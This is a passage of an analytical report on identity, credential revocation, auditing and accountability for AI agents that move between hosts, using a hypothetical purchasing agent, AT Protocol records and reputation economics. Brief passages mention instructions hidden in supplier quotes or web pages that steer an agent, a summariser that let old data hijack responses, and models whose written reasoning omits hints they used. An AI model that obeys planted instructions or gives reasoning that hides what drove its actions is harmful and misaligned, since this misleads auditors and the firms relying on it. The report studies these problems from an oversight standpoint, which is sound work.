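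2. It publishes the list as a signed string of bits, with 0 for valid and 1 for revoked.
3. To revoke the agent's credential, it changes bit 4,213 to 1 and publishes the list again.
4. A supplier downloads the list, verifies the signature and looks at bit 4,213.

The supplier downloads the whole list, so firm A does not learn which credential the supplier is checking. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), the agent's own wallet checks the list before presenting a credential. This could stop an honest operator's agent from using a revoked credential by mistake, but a supplier that does not trust the operator still has to check the list itself.

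**Short expiry.** The same proposal considers tokens that last only five minutes. The agent must keep requesting new ones, so the issuer can revoke its access by refusing the next request. Suppliers need only check the expiry time. But the renewals slow the agent down, and a system that can revoke permissions at every level of a chain of sub-agents gets slower as the chain gets longer.

**Shared security signals.** An issuer can also notify suppliers as soon as it revokes a credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), which identity providers use to send these notices to subscribed services. CAEP builds on the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which South and colleagues say can spread revocations in near-real time.

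Signals are fast, but they reach only the services that have subscribed. If the purchasing agent shows its credential to a new supplier, firm A may not know to notify that supplier. South and colleagues also call revocation "largely unsolved" for tokens that an agent can pass on to sub-agents without contacting the issuer. If firm A revokes the original token, it has no clear way to tell everyone who relies on the tokens derived from it.

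Firm A can avoid some of these problems by never giving the agent the credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe token vaults, which store the real credentials and give the agent only a reference to them. When the agent places an order, the vault can make the request on its behalf. Firm A can then cancel the reference inside its own systems without waiting for suppliers to learn about it, although this works only for actions that go through the vault.

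### How long a revoked credential keeps working

The longest time that a supplier could go on accepting a revoked credential depends on three quantities:

- L, the credential's remaining lifetime when firm A revokes it;
- C, the longest time that a cache may keep an old copy of the status list;
- I, the longest time that the supplier relies on one status check before it makes another.

The worst-case delay is D = min(L, C + I).

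For example, firm A revokes the ordering credential at 12:00. A cache saved the status list at 11:59 and keeps each copy for an hour. At 12:58, the supplier checks the credential and receives the old list, which still shows it as valid. The supplier checks once a day, so it accepts the credential until 12:58 the next day. The delay is just under C + I, which is 25 hours. If the credential expired at 15:00 on the first day, the delay would be three hours, because L would be smaller than C + I.

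If the purchasing agent places one order every ten minutes, the consequences vary enormously:

| Arrangement | L | C | I | Worst-case delay | Orders in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived credential, no status checks | 200 days | None | No checks | 200 days | 28,800 |
| Long-lived credential, daily checks | 200 days | 1 hour | 24 hours | 25 hours | 150 |
| Long-lived credential, check at every order | 200 days | 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour | 6 |
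| Five-minute token, no status checks | 5 minutes | None | No checks | 5 minutes | 1 |

At $500 an order, daily checks could let through $75,000 of unwanted purchases, compared with $3,000 if the supplier checked at every order. The formula assumes that firm A publishes the revocation immediately and that the supplier checks the expiry date each time. It leaves out the time firm A takes to notice the fault, which could easily be longer than the other delays combined. It covers only new orders, since revoking the credential does not cancel orders that suppliers have already accepted.

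Several caches in a row lengthen the delay. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organisations, news of a revocation may pass through a blockchain, a central platform, an index and the caches of individual servers. If three caches each kept old copies for an hour, C could reach three hours. *OpenAgenet* therefore recommends that every check report where the status came from, when it was observed and how fresh it is.

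*Provable Authority* sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence according to the risk of the transaction. A supplier could accept a day-old status when the agent asks for a quote but demand a current one before shipping $50,000 of goods.

The agent's own software can cause the same kind of delay. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent ask for confirmation before it commits, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period.

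The delay can cost firm A money even if it acted promptly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised may still be bound by deals the agent makes after the company revokes that authority. This protects suppliers who deal with the agent in good faith and have not heard about the revocation. Firm A therefore has a reason to notify its regular suppliers directly, as well as update a list they may not check.

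### Short-lived certificates on the web

Websites have used revocable certificates for decades. A certificate links a site's domain name to a public key, and anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site. Browsers used to check with the issuer whether a certificate had been revoked, but most loaded the site anyway if they received no response. An attacker who could block the check could therefore keep using a stolen key. Google's Chrome stopped making these checks by default in 2012. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, closed its service for responding to them in August 2025, mainly because the checks could reveal which websites people were visiting.

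Issuers and browser makers have been shortening certificate lifetimes. In April 2025, their joint standards group, the CA/Browser Forum, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days and need no revocation checks. Browsers still use lists of revoked certificates, and some download these lists in advance, but a short lifetime limits how long a browser will accept a revoked certificate that is missing from its list.

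This is good evidence that issuers can replace credentials frequently on a very large scale, but weaker evidence that expiry alone would be enough for AI agents. The purchasing agent could place 864 orders in six days, so its ordering credential would need a much shorter lifetime than a website's certificate.

Reid and colleagues point out that current decentralised identity systems are poorly suited to agents that run for weeks or months, because their credentials expire quickly and need frequent reissuing. With five-minute tokens, the purchasing agent would have to renew its token 8,640 times in 30 days. If the issuer went offline for six hours, an honest agent would lose its access for almost all of that time. The agent might also schedule a delivery for three weeks later, after the token it used had expired, and the supplier would need to know whether the token had to be valid at the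 time of the order or at the time of delivery.

Time limits can also be too loose for fast agents. South and colleagues suggest limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, so that the possible damage is predictable even if revocation is slow. With a limit of 20 orders of up to $500, the purchasing agent could spend at most $10,000 before it needed a new credential. But someone has to keep a shared count, because if each supplier counted only its own orders, the agent could place 20 with each of them.

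Websites can manage frequent renewals partly because their domain names stay the same while the certificates change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly recommends giving agents a stable identity record with narrow permissions that expire quickly. The purchasing agent could keep its DID for years, while its permission to place orders lasted an hour at a time. Portable identity need not slow down revocation, as long as the DID alone does not authorize the agent to do anything.

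Deciding who should issue the permissions is harder. Certificates spread across the web with the help of Let's Encrypt, which issues them automatically and for free. Reid and colleagues find no equally trusted issuer for AI agents, and no organisation with the standing and funding to create one. Renewing a website's certificate is also simpler, because the issuer only has to check that the applicant still controls the domain. Renewing the purchasing agent's permission should require checking that the agent still behaves properly. Otherwise, the issuer is just repeating last week's decision. Firm A could issue the permissions itself and refuse to renew them if the agent developed a fault, but that would not protect suppliers if firm A were dishonest.

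## Auditing an agent that has changed hosts

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 laptops in March, while its account is at H1, and firm A moves the account to H2 in April. The supplier sends its invoice in June, and firm A replies that it only wanted 40. An investigator, who might work for an insurer or a court, would have four questions:

1. Which agent placed the order?
2. On whose authority did it act?
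3. What had the agent read, and what had its model and tools returned, before it placed the order?
4. Is anything missing from the record?

The second question can be hard even when every login is valid. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that an agent may take a series of permitted steps that together produce something nobody approved. They also warn that accountability can get lost whenever one agent passes work to another. The investigator therefore needs a record of both the order and the steps that led to it.

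A portable account is good evidence on the first question. It helps much less with the other three.

### What the portable record proves

The order confirmation keeps the same address after the move, and the PLC directory's public log shows that the account was at H1 in March and has been at H2 since April. The log also includes changes that a higher-ranked key later cancelled, so an attempted takeover would be visible. The investigator needs no help from firm A or either host.

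The log also lets the investigator check old signatures. A commit, the signed object that covers the whole repository, does not record which key was used to sign it, and after the move the agent's DID document lists only H2's key. But the log still contains H1's key and the dates when it was valid. If the supplier saved a signed copy of the order in March, the investigator can check it in June even if H1 has closed.

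The log is weaker evidence of who wanted a change. In *Risks of DID:PLC*, timburks.me describes the log of a personal account to which Bluesky made two consecutive changes. The first changed the handle, which the user had requested. The second moved the account to a different host and replaced its signing key, which the user had not requested. The log does not show that difference. For the purchasing agent, the investigator can work out which rotation key signed the move. If it was firm A's key, firm A or someone who had stolen the key must have approved the move. If it was H1's key, the investigator would have to ask H1 who requested the move.

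### Whose act a signature shows

H1, the account host, holds the agent's signing key. kevinak.se (2026) points out that the host can still sign as the user even if the user has registered a higher-ranked rotation key, and argues that users should have a clear way to audit what their host has signed. If firm A claims that H1 invented the laptop order, the signature cannot settle the dispute, because an order forged by H1 would have the same signature as a real one.

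H1's access logs might settle it by showing that the agent's program logged in and submitted the record. But those logs are private, and H1, the suspect, would be supplying the evidence. Firm A could avoid this problem by having the agent sign each order with a second key that H1 never holds, and including that signature in the record. The second signature would then move to H2 with the order.

Moving to H2 also changes what the main signature shows. The AT Protocol signs commits rather than individual records, and Newbold and Holmgren require a new commit whenever the signing key changes, even if no record has changed. From April onwards, H2's signature therefore covers the March order, although H2 had nothing to do with the agent in March. A valid signature in June shows that H2 presents the order as part of the agent's record. To find out what H1 signed in March, the investigator needs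 a commit saved before the move, since current repositories do not usually link to earlier commits.

Dates are also open to doubt. Each commit has a revision number, which the host controls and normally bases on its clock. Many applications also use a timestamp as the key for each record, and the account holder can choose that timestamp. On the live network, services ignore commits with a revision number no higher than the last one they saw, so a host cannot easily backdate a commit. That check does not protect a file that someone produces months later as evidence. Anyone who still had H1's old key could sign a commit in June and date it to March, and the directory's log would show that the key was valid in March. The investigator would need a second copy that someone independent had held since March.

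### Ten orders, two deletions

Integrity means that no one has altered the records since the host signed them. It doesn't guarantee completeness, because someone may have removed a record altogether.

The purchasing agent publishes ten order confirmations at H1 in March. Orders 4 and 7 are embarrassing mistakes, so firm A deletes both confirmations on 30 March and moves the account to H2 on 2 April. In June, the investigator downloads the repository from H2 and finds eight confirmations. The DID is correct, the log accounts for the move, every hash matches and H2's signature is valid, so none of these checks reveals the two missing confirmations.

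An auditor cannot tell from the hashes that records have been deleted. In Newbold and Holmgren's design, the top hash of the tree depends only on the records now in it, not on the sequence in which the agent added them. A repository that once held ten orders and now holds eight has the same top hash as one that only ever held those eight.

The AT Protocol's developers intended this. Its rules for accounts expect services to treat deleted content as if it had never existed, unless the application adds an explicit marker showing that something was there. This is suitable for a post that someone regrets, but not for a purchasing record. Firm A's application could publish such markers, or number the orders from 1 to 10 so that the gaps at 4 and 7 would be obvious.

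The protocol does stop other parties from hiding orders. If a relay offered the investigator a copy of the repository without order 5, the remaining records would not match the signed top hash. Newbold and Holmgren call repositories complete, meaning they contain all of an account's current public records, but the account holder decides which records are current.

### What other copies could reveal

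When firm A deleted order 4, H1 sent a message to the relays that subscribe to it. According to Newbold and Holmgren, such a message contains the deleted record's place in the repository and its hash, but not its text. It also contains the new signed commit and enough of the tree for a recipient to check the deletion as follows:

1. The recipient puts the deleted entry back into the partial tree.
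2. It recalculates the top hash.
3. It compares the result with the top hash in the previous signed commit.

If the two match, a record with that hash was in the repository before the deletion and absent afterwards. The investigator could then ask supplier 4 for its copy of the order and hash it. If that hash matched the missing record's, it would show that the order was the record firm A deleted.

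Finding someone who still has the messages is difficult. Relays used to keep a full copy of every repository, but AT Protocol's *Relay Updates for Sync v1.1* (2025) describes a new version that keeps only recent messages, for a period the operator chooses. Storing 24 hours of messages took a couple of hundred gigabytes. At 200 gigabytes a day, a year would take about 73 terabytes. Few operators are likely to pay for that, so by June the messages from 30 March would probably be gone.

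A mirror of the whole network would not restore them either. *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026) describes a planned mirror of every public repository, supported by a $20,000 grant from Bluesky for development and a year of operation. It is mainly meant to help users and apps when a host goes offline, so it would be valuable if H2 disappeared. But it will keep each repository's current state, not its history, and will delete whatever users delete. The project's website, *Hubble Atmosphere Mirror* (microcosm), describes it as almost ready but not officially launched.

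The mirror might still provide a clue. Microcosm's *API documentation* describes draft functions that would report how often an account had changed hosts and how often the mirror had to refetch the whole repository. The mirror might also count the commits it had received. If the agent published ten orders one at a time and firm A deleted two separately, the count would be at least 12, with only eight orders remaining. Edits to existing orders could also explain the difference, but the investigator would at least know to ask about it.

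| Where the investigator looks | What it could reveal | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | Eight orders | It has no trace of the other two |
| A relay | The two deletions, with hashes | It has probably discarded the messages by June |
| A network mirror | The move, and perhaps a suspicious number of commits | It deletes records when users do |
| An app that saved the original posts | All ten orders | It should have removed the deleted ones |
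| Suppliers 4 and 7 | The missing orders themselves | The investigator may not know whom to ask |
| H1 | Backups and access logs | It may refuse, or no longer have them |

In the case shown in the table's fourth row, a public archive with all ten orders would be very useful to the investigator. But AT Protocol's *Sync* says mirrors should apply deletions within seconds or minutes and advises against publishing bulk archives, so such an archive would exist only if someone had ignored this advice.

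The suppliers are the best source, since businesses normally keep their own orders. If supplier 4 also saved the commit and the part of the tree that leads to its order, it can prove that H1 signed for the order. But this only works when the supplier has a reason to come forward. If order 7 was part of a kickback scheme between supplier 7 and someone at firm A, neither would volunteer a copy.

Firm A could remove the orders less conspicuously during the move by leaving them out of the copy it loads into H2. H2 might not detect the omission unless it compared that copy with H1's, and nobody would send a deletion message for either order. After a migration, the new host tells other services to reset their view of the account, without listing what has changed. A service that had kept a table of the agent's earlier records would find two missing when it fetched the new repository, but one that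 first encountered the agent in May would detect nothing unusual.

An investigator who relies on a relay should also compare it with another one. AT Protocol notes that subscribers can detect gaps in the updates to one repository, but may not notice if a relay withholds every message about an account. Bluesky's *Relay* explains that several organisations run independent relays, and that relays verify signatures and structure without interpreting the records. A relay would therefore treat the deletion of a purchase order like any other deletion.

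### Private logs

Even all ten confirmations would not explain why the agent ordered 400 laptops. Perhaps someone at firm A typed an extra zero, a tool returned the wrong stock figure, or a supplier hid an instruction in its quote. The evidence for each of these is in private logs:

| Evidence | Who normally has it | Effect of moving the account to H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation | H1, then H2 | Moves with the account |
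| Logins and requests to publish | H1 | Stay at H1; H2 starts its own log |
| Private messages with the supplier | The messaging service | Stay there if the service is separate from the account host |
| Tool calls and results | Firm A or its runtime host | None |
| Prompts and model outputs | Firm A, and provider M if it keeps them | None |
| Permission to spend money | Firm A | None |

For the last three rows, the investigator should worry more about a change of runtime host or model provider. If firm A cancels its cloud contract, the cloud company may erase the rented machine, and the logs on it will be lost unless firm A has copied them or has a legal duty to keep them.

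The evidence at H1 may also be temporary. According to the AT Protocol's migration guide, the old account remains at H1 after the move, deactivated, and the user can still log in. Firm A can set a date for the account's deletion. An investigator who learns of the move should therefore immediately ask H1 to preserve the account and its access logs.

The investigator also has to rely mostly on private records to establish whether the agent had authority to place the order. The DID identifies the agent, but the spending limit may be in a credential, an email or a setting in firm A's purchasing software. If the agent received its instructions from another agent, the investigator needs records of that exchange too. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model called ARIA that records each delegation between agents as a separate link that others can verify cryptographically. A portable account does not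 create such a record, but an investigator who had one could trace the laptop order back to the person who first approved it.

A single operator has an advantage here. If one company runs the account, the program and the model, it can keep every step in one log, much as Anthropic's managed service does for model and tool calls. The investigator could make one request and trace the order from the supplier's quote to the model's decision, without matching five sets of clocks and identifiers.

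The same company could also alter or withhold the whole log, and it might want to if its own software caused the mistake. A false entry is easier to catch when several companies hold parts of the evidence. If firm A's log shows the model's request as 40 laptops but provider M's copy shows 400, the investigator knows at least one of the records is wrong.

Firm A can have both a complete log and a portable account, because a complete log depends on how the firm organises its records and does not require a server-bound identifier. The firm could store all of its agent's private logs in one system, file them under the agent's DID and keep using that system after the account moves to H2. It could also get much of the benefit of separate records by regularly sending the log's hashes to an independent party, which would expose later edits without revealing the contents.

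### Void's published reasoning

Void, the conversational agent on Bluesky, publishes its memories, tool calls and reasoning traces (the text the underlying model produces while the agent works). Its operator, Cameron Pfiffer, requires it to save a long-term memory each time it posts. In one example, anyone can read the terms Void uses to search its memory for earlier discussions about autonomous scheduling. Void is unusually open. Swift notes that many agents on the network are not open source, so outsiders can only learn about them by talking to them.

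An auditor could rely on these records to establish what Void's account published, and anyone who saves a signed copy can later prove that a record has changed. The records could also help with simple factual questions on which Pfiffer's essay is inconsistent. The essay puts Void's start in early 2024 in some places, but elsewhere dates its active development from June 2025. It also gives two post counts, more than 30,000 and 38,000. The directory's log would show when someone created Void's identity, and the repository would show how many posts Void has now, though not how many it has deleted.

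The records do not cover everything that affects Void's behaviour. The documentation for *void* describes several other sources of information and control:

- Void's memory system on the Letta platform includes a searchable database of all its past conversations.
- The operator can send Void a message directly from the command line.
- Local folders hold notifications that caused errors and notifications that Void decided not to answer.
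- A local file lists accounts that Void should answer less often, by default 10% of the time.
- Void's program saves debugging data from its conversations on X in local files.

Suppose a user complains that Void ignored a question. The model might have decided not to reply, the program might have failed, or the user might be on the operator's list. An auditor with the local files could tell which explanation is right, but one with only Void's posts and published reasoning might not.

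Summaries create another gap for auditors. When a conversation gets too long for the model, Void's software replaces the older part with a summary. The documentation describes a fault in which the summarising step treated old search results as current instructions, so historical data could "accidentally hijack current responses". A setting now prevents this. If the fault had caused a strange post, an auditor would need the summary the model received, because the model's reasoning might seem sensible to someone who hadn't seen that summary.

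The published reasoning also may not fully match what drove an action. Pfiffer uses the traces to explain Void's behaviour. In one case, they indicated that Void was deliberately trying to train a newer agent, which Pfiffer had not programmed it to do. That explanation may well be right, but the host's signature on a trace proves only that the account published the text. The operator's software could have left out part of the reasoning, and some model providers return a summary instead of the original.

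Even the full original text can be misleading. Researchers put hints in test questions and found that models often used the hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. An agent could likewise choose a supplier because of an instruction hidden in a web page, then publish a reasonable price comparison that doesn't mention it.

An auditor could test the explanation by running the agent again without the suspicious web page. If it chose a different supplier, the page probably mattered. But this requires the same model version, instructions, memory and tool results, and much of that is in private logs. Models can also give different answers to the same input, so the auditor would have to repeat the test many times. Without such a test, published reasoning can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

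Published tool calls are more reliable because someone else can often check them. If Void's record shows that it fetched a web page at 14:05, the website's log may include the request. If the purchasing agent's record shows an order for 40 laptops, the supplier can compare that record with the order it received.

Even Void's public record can omit instructions that its operator gives from the command line, so Void does not meet the condition in Pfiffer's argument that "you can't have hidden manipulation when it's all on the public record". Pfiffer does accept that transparency is not enough for safety, partly because people could read every post by ten agents but would need software to follow 10,000.

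Keeping old versions of an agent's memory would help an auditor more than publishing only the latest one. Swift describes Strix, an agent whose memory is stored in git, a version-control system that records changes to files. With access to that history, an auditor could see what Strix's memory contained on the day it made a particular post. The operator could still rewrite the history, so the auditor would want a copy of it, or of its hashes, kept outside the operator's control.

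### Do server-bound names fragment the record?

Rodriguez's concern that a change of address makes audit logs ambiguous would apply on Mastodon. The logs would list the March orders under the agent's H1 address and the May orders under its H2 address. If H1 had closed, the auditor might have only firm A's statement as evidence that the two accounts belonged to one agent.

It is less clear how much trouble this causes in practice, because Rodriguez's experiments do not measure how long an audit takes or how often auditors confuse two agents. Firm A could also prevent most of the confusion by keeping a dated list of the agent's old and new names, which is much easier to produce than a missing log of tool calls.

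Rodriguez's own scheme needs something similar, because an agent gets a new name whenever its job or the organisation vouching for it changes. Rodriguez suggests that a future version could put the old name in the renamed agent's signed token. Until then, organisations that need continuity should record the link between the two names themselves, with approval from whoever issued them.

For a server-bound account, the best proof of such a connection would come from the old host. A portable account's log already contains the connection, so the auditor can read it even after H1 has closed or is in dispute with firm A. This helps the auditor find all of an agent's surviving records, but not recover the ones that firm A has deleted.

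An unchanged name can also confuse an auditor by hiding a change of model. If firm A replaced the model in April, an auditor looking for a pattern of errors would need to examine the records from before and after the change separately. The auditor would find the date in firm A's deployment logs, since the DID log would not include it.

### The privacy cost of a permanent history

PLC Directory's specification warns that nobody can remove personal information in old handles from the log, even after someone deactivates the identity. The log does not contain email or IP addresses, but if an employee called Maria Silva first tested the purchasing agent under the handle maria-silva.example, her name would remain in the log after firm A changed the handle to its own.

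Keys can expose connections too. If firm A registered the same personal rotation key for two agents that were supposed to bid independently, anyone could see from the log that the same party probably controlled both. This would help an investigator looking into rigged bids, but it would also expose an activist who used one key for a public account and an anonymous one. A careful fraudster would avoid detection by creating a new key for each agent. Accounts that share a key also don't always have the same owner, since all the accounts on Bluesky's hosts share rotation keys.

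As a result, the agent's old handles and hosts stay public forever, but firm A can delete the laptop order itself, which is the part of the record an investigator of that order needs most.

Making every record permanent would create a larger privacy problem, especially for agents that publish as much as Void does. Void keeps notes about the people it talks to, and its published memories can describe conversations with particular users. Those users can delete their own posts, but only someone with access to Void's account or its host can delete a record from Void's repository. If the protocol prevented all deletions, an operator could not hide a bad order, but it also could not remove a memory containing someone's medical history.

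## Who answers for an agent after it moves

After the investigator traces the laptop order to the agent's DID, the supplier still needs someone to sue, because a DID cannot appear in court or pay damages. The DID stays the same when the account moves from H1 to H2, whether or not anyone knows who operates the agent.

A persistent identifier lets people recognise the same account over time. To hold someone responsible, they also need evidence of which person or company was operating the agent when it placed the order. A handle under firm A's domain is a good clue, though a domain's owner may not be public.

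### Linking an agent to a legal identity

Chan and colleagues call this link identity binding in their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure. Someone first authenticates a legal identity, such as a company's, and then links it to an agent or to the agent's actions. For example, an online marketplace could check firm A's entry in the company register and record the purchasing agent's DID under firm A's name. If a bank has checked firm A's papers but doesn't know which agents the firm runs, it has authenticated firm A without binding any agent to the firm.

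The link binding an agent to the person or company that answers for it need not be public. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's number plate and the registry behind it. A trusted intermediary could hold a firm's details and release them for a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Confidentiality matters because requiring everyone to reveal their names could endanger whistleblowers, among others, and Chan and colleagues do not think binding is appropriate for every use of agents. Binding also leaves open how to divide the blame, which might be shared by the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them both.

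The link is only as reliable as whoever checks it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. A careless issuer of agent credentials could attract dishonest operators in the same way.

### Agent IDs and their limits

An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), would give an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's chat session, which is much smaller than an account. The ID contains a unique identifier and information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

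The purchasing agent could go through thousands of instances under one DID. If provider M fine-tuned the model, the part of the instance ID that names the system would change while the DID stayed the same. Instance IDs could therefore reveal some changes that a portable account hides.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several web services. Each service can block it, but only an ID that works across services lets them all report the same agent to the company running it, which can then shut it down. In another, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make scam calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the links between IDs lead the police back to the first agent and its user. According to the paper, the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only have saved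 time.

The scheme has several weaknesses:

- People who run models on their own machines have no company to issue an ID.
- Users can break the link between two instances by copying a conversation into a new one by hand.
- Someone with a good ID can lend it, or buy goods with it and pass them on.
- If the security is poor, an attacker's agent can present someone else's ID, and an innocent user may get the blame.

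For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly with agents that make payments or contact people. They also warned investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Developers have since built many ways to recognise an agent, including Entra's directory entries, signed A2A cards and Web Bot Auth, but few authenticate a legal identity. Entra has little need to, because a company already knows that the agents in its directory belong to it. Web Bot Auth links an agent to a domain, and rookery, the AT Protocol host for agents, lets an agent join without naming its operator.

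Ramil and colleagues propose binding each agent's DID to a human who is responsible for it, and who would sign a time-limited authorisation and put up collateral before the agent acted. Their formal design has security proofs, but operators would have to be persuaded to adopt it, because they can now join open networks without authorisation or collateral.

Whether anyone can require such a link depends on where the agent works. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Firm A can require a named owner for every agent on its own network, and a marketplace can require one from its members. On the open AT Protocol network, each supplier has to decide for itself whether to deal with an agent whose operator it cannot identify.

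### Can an agent leave its record behind?

Supporters of portability argue that it makes agents more accountable. In *AT Protocol for Agents*, published in May 2026, Gasquez argues that platforms are hostile to agents partly because agents have no way to earn trust. An agent that misbehaves can return with a new API key, a new account and no history. On the AT Protocol, an agent's interactions form a public record that follows it between hosts, so it can't shed its reputation by moving. Anyone considering dealing with the agent could see, for example, six months of useful work or a betrayal. Communities could also label a bad agent without waiting for its host to act.

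This is right about moving, since a label on the agent's DID applies at every host. But firm A can also leave the bad record at H1 and connect the same program to a new, free DID. The owner of an identity with a bad record loses nothing by abandoning it, so Gasquez's claim that it is hard to burn an identity holds only for one with a good record, which took months to build.

### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

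Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens when people can change their names this easily. In their model, a large population of traders meets in random pairs, round after round. Each trader can be honest or cheat, with these results:

| | The other trader is honest | The other trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You are honest** | You each gain 1 point | You lose 1; the other gains 2 |
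| **You cheat** | You gain 2; the other loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

After each round, a fraction α of the traders leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up what any identifier has done before. A trader can take a new identifier at any time for free, and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

If traders could not change identifiers, they could punish a cheat by cheating them in the next round. Everyone would have a reason to be honest, and each trader would average 1 point a round. If new identifiers are free, a cheat can take 2 points, return under a new name and meet another trusting partner.

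Traders could stop this by all refusing to cooperate after anyone cheats, but then a single malicious trader or honest mistake would ruin trade for everybody. Friedman and Resnick show that an arrangement in which newcomers "pay their dues" is sturdier. When an established trader meets a newcomer, the established trader sometimes cheats while the newcomer stays honest. Established traders are discouraged from cheating one another and starting over because they would have to go through this again as newcomers.

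When the population is large and mistakes are rare, established traders must cheat newcomers with probability

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

and the average payoff per trader in each round is

V = 1 − α / (2 − α).

With 1,000 purchasing agents and α = 0.1, for example, each agent stays for ten rounds on average, and 100 agents in any round are newcomers.

1. Established agents cheat newcomers with probability q = 1 / (0.9 × 1.9), or about 58% of the time.
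2. A newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting an established agent, so its expected payoff in the first round is 1 − (2 × 0.9 × 0.585), or about −0.05 points.
3. An established agent averages 1 + (0.1 × 0.585), or about 1.06 points.
4. An established agent that cheats a partner gains 1 extra point. If it starts again under a new name, it earns 1.11 points less in the next round. It has a 90% chance of still being there, so the expected loss is also 1 point, and cheating brings no profit.
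5. The average payoff is 0.947 points. The whole population loses about 53 points a round compared with permanent identifiers, although nobody is abusing the system.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, under these conditions and with α below 0.3, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. The loss grows when participants come and go quickly, from about 1% at α = 0.02 to about 14% at α = 0.25, where an agent lasts only four rounds on average. This is a bad sign for markets in which operators constantly create and discard agents.

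In practice, newcomers' dues are usually milder than in the model. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. People trading game cards online expected a trader with no reputation to send their card first. A supplier might likewise demand payment in advance from a purchasing agent whose DID was a week old, and an honest new firm would have to accept those terms too.

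In Friedman and Resnick's model, traders can also lose their identifiers by accident and then have to start again as newcomers. When botsin.space closed, the same thing happened to any bot whose owner missed the deadline. In the example above, an honest agent that lost its identifier would get 1.11 fewer points in the next round. Portable identity can prevent accidental loss if the operator has a rotation key or the old host helps, but it does not increase the penalty for starting again on purpose.

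### Why not charge for a new identity?

A fee would discourage operators from starting again, but a fair one is hard to set. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor participants value money 100 times as highly as rich ones. With α = 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 units to stop the rich from cheating and paying again. That fee is equivalent to 1.11 points for a rich participant but 111 for a poor one, who earns only 10 points from a lifetime of honest trading, so the poor would stay away.

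Xu and colleagues estimated that registering an AgentDID identity on Ethereum costs $0.88, which is far too little to deter someone who can make $500 from one fraudulent order. Ramil and colleagues propose collateral, which could be larger than a fee because an honest operator would get it back. But someone has to decide when an agent has misbehaved badly enough to lose it, which is why Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to bonds.

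"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" proposes a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer gives each person at most one per community, without publishing the person's real name. Participants can still use ordinary identifiers, but others will distrust those who do. Honest newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they earn trust, because everyone knows that they cannot start again under a new once-in-a-lifetime identifier. If the issuer used a cryptographic technique called blind signatures, people would not have to trust it as much to keep their names secret.

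This is harder to arrange for AI agents, since one firm may have good reasons to run 50 of them. An issuer could give each operator a single identifier and list all of that operator's agents under it. But if the operators are companies, the issuer would also have to find out who owns them, because a dishonest owner could get a new identifier by registering another company.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

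Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, shows how many identities people will create when nothing limits them. On 31 January, the security company Wiz found the site's database exposed. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so anyone could have registered millions more with a simple program.

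Each owner had 88 of these agents on average and could make another in moments, so an owner could switch to a different agent if other users shunned one. Friedman and Resnick's model does not cover this case, because each of its traders uses one identifier at a time. An operator with 88 agents could keep a few in good standing, cheat with the rest and have them all praise one another.

The figures do not show that anyone did so. The average does not show how the agents were distributed, and a few owners may have had most of them. The 17,000 are also accounts, not verified people. Moltbook's agents used the site's own keys and could not move elsewhere, so this is evidence about easily created identities in general, not about portable ones.

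Even a reliable list of owners would not have settled who was responsible for a particular post, because the database also exposed the tokens agents used to log in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with a valid token could have acted as the agent.

### When the identity outlives its operator

Critics of portable identity have the opposite worry, that a good record will survive after the people who earned it have gone.

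Firm A could sell the purchasing agent's DID to firm B by signing one operation that replaces its rotation key with firm B's. If firm A signs with the highest-ranked key, nobody can reverse the change. The PLC directory's log would show a new key, but the entry would look the same if firm A had replaced its own key for security. Suppliers would see the same DID and history.

Suppose ten suppliers each let the agent order $5,000 of goods on credit because it has always paid. Firm B, which had no part in building that payment record, buys the identity for $8,000, places $50,000 of orders and disappears without paying.

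Sales can also do some good. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, skilled sellers pass their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, owners have a reason to behave well until the end because they can sell their names. Otherwise, Firm A would have little to lose by cheating on the agent's last few orders.

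Firm A could transfer a server-bound account too, by giving firm B the password for H1. Portability would also let firm B move the account away from the host whose operator knew that firm A owned it. Other systems make a sale easier to notice, because an ERC-8004 token has a recorded owner and an agent:// name has to change when a different organisation starts vouching for the agent.

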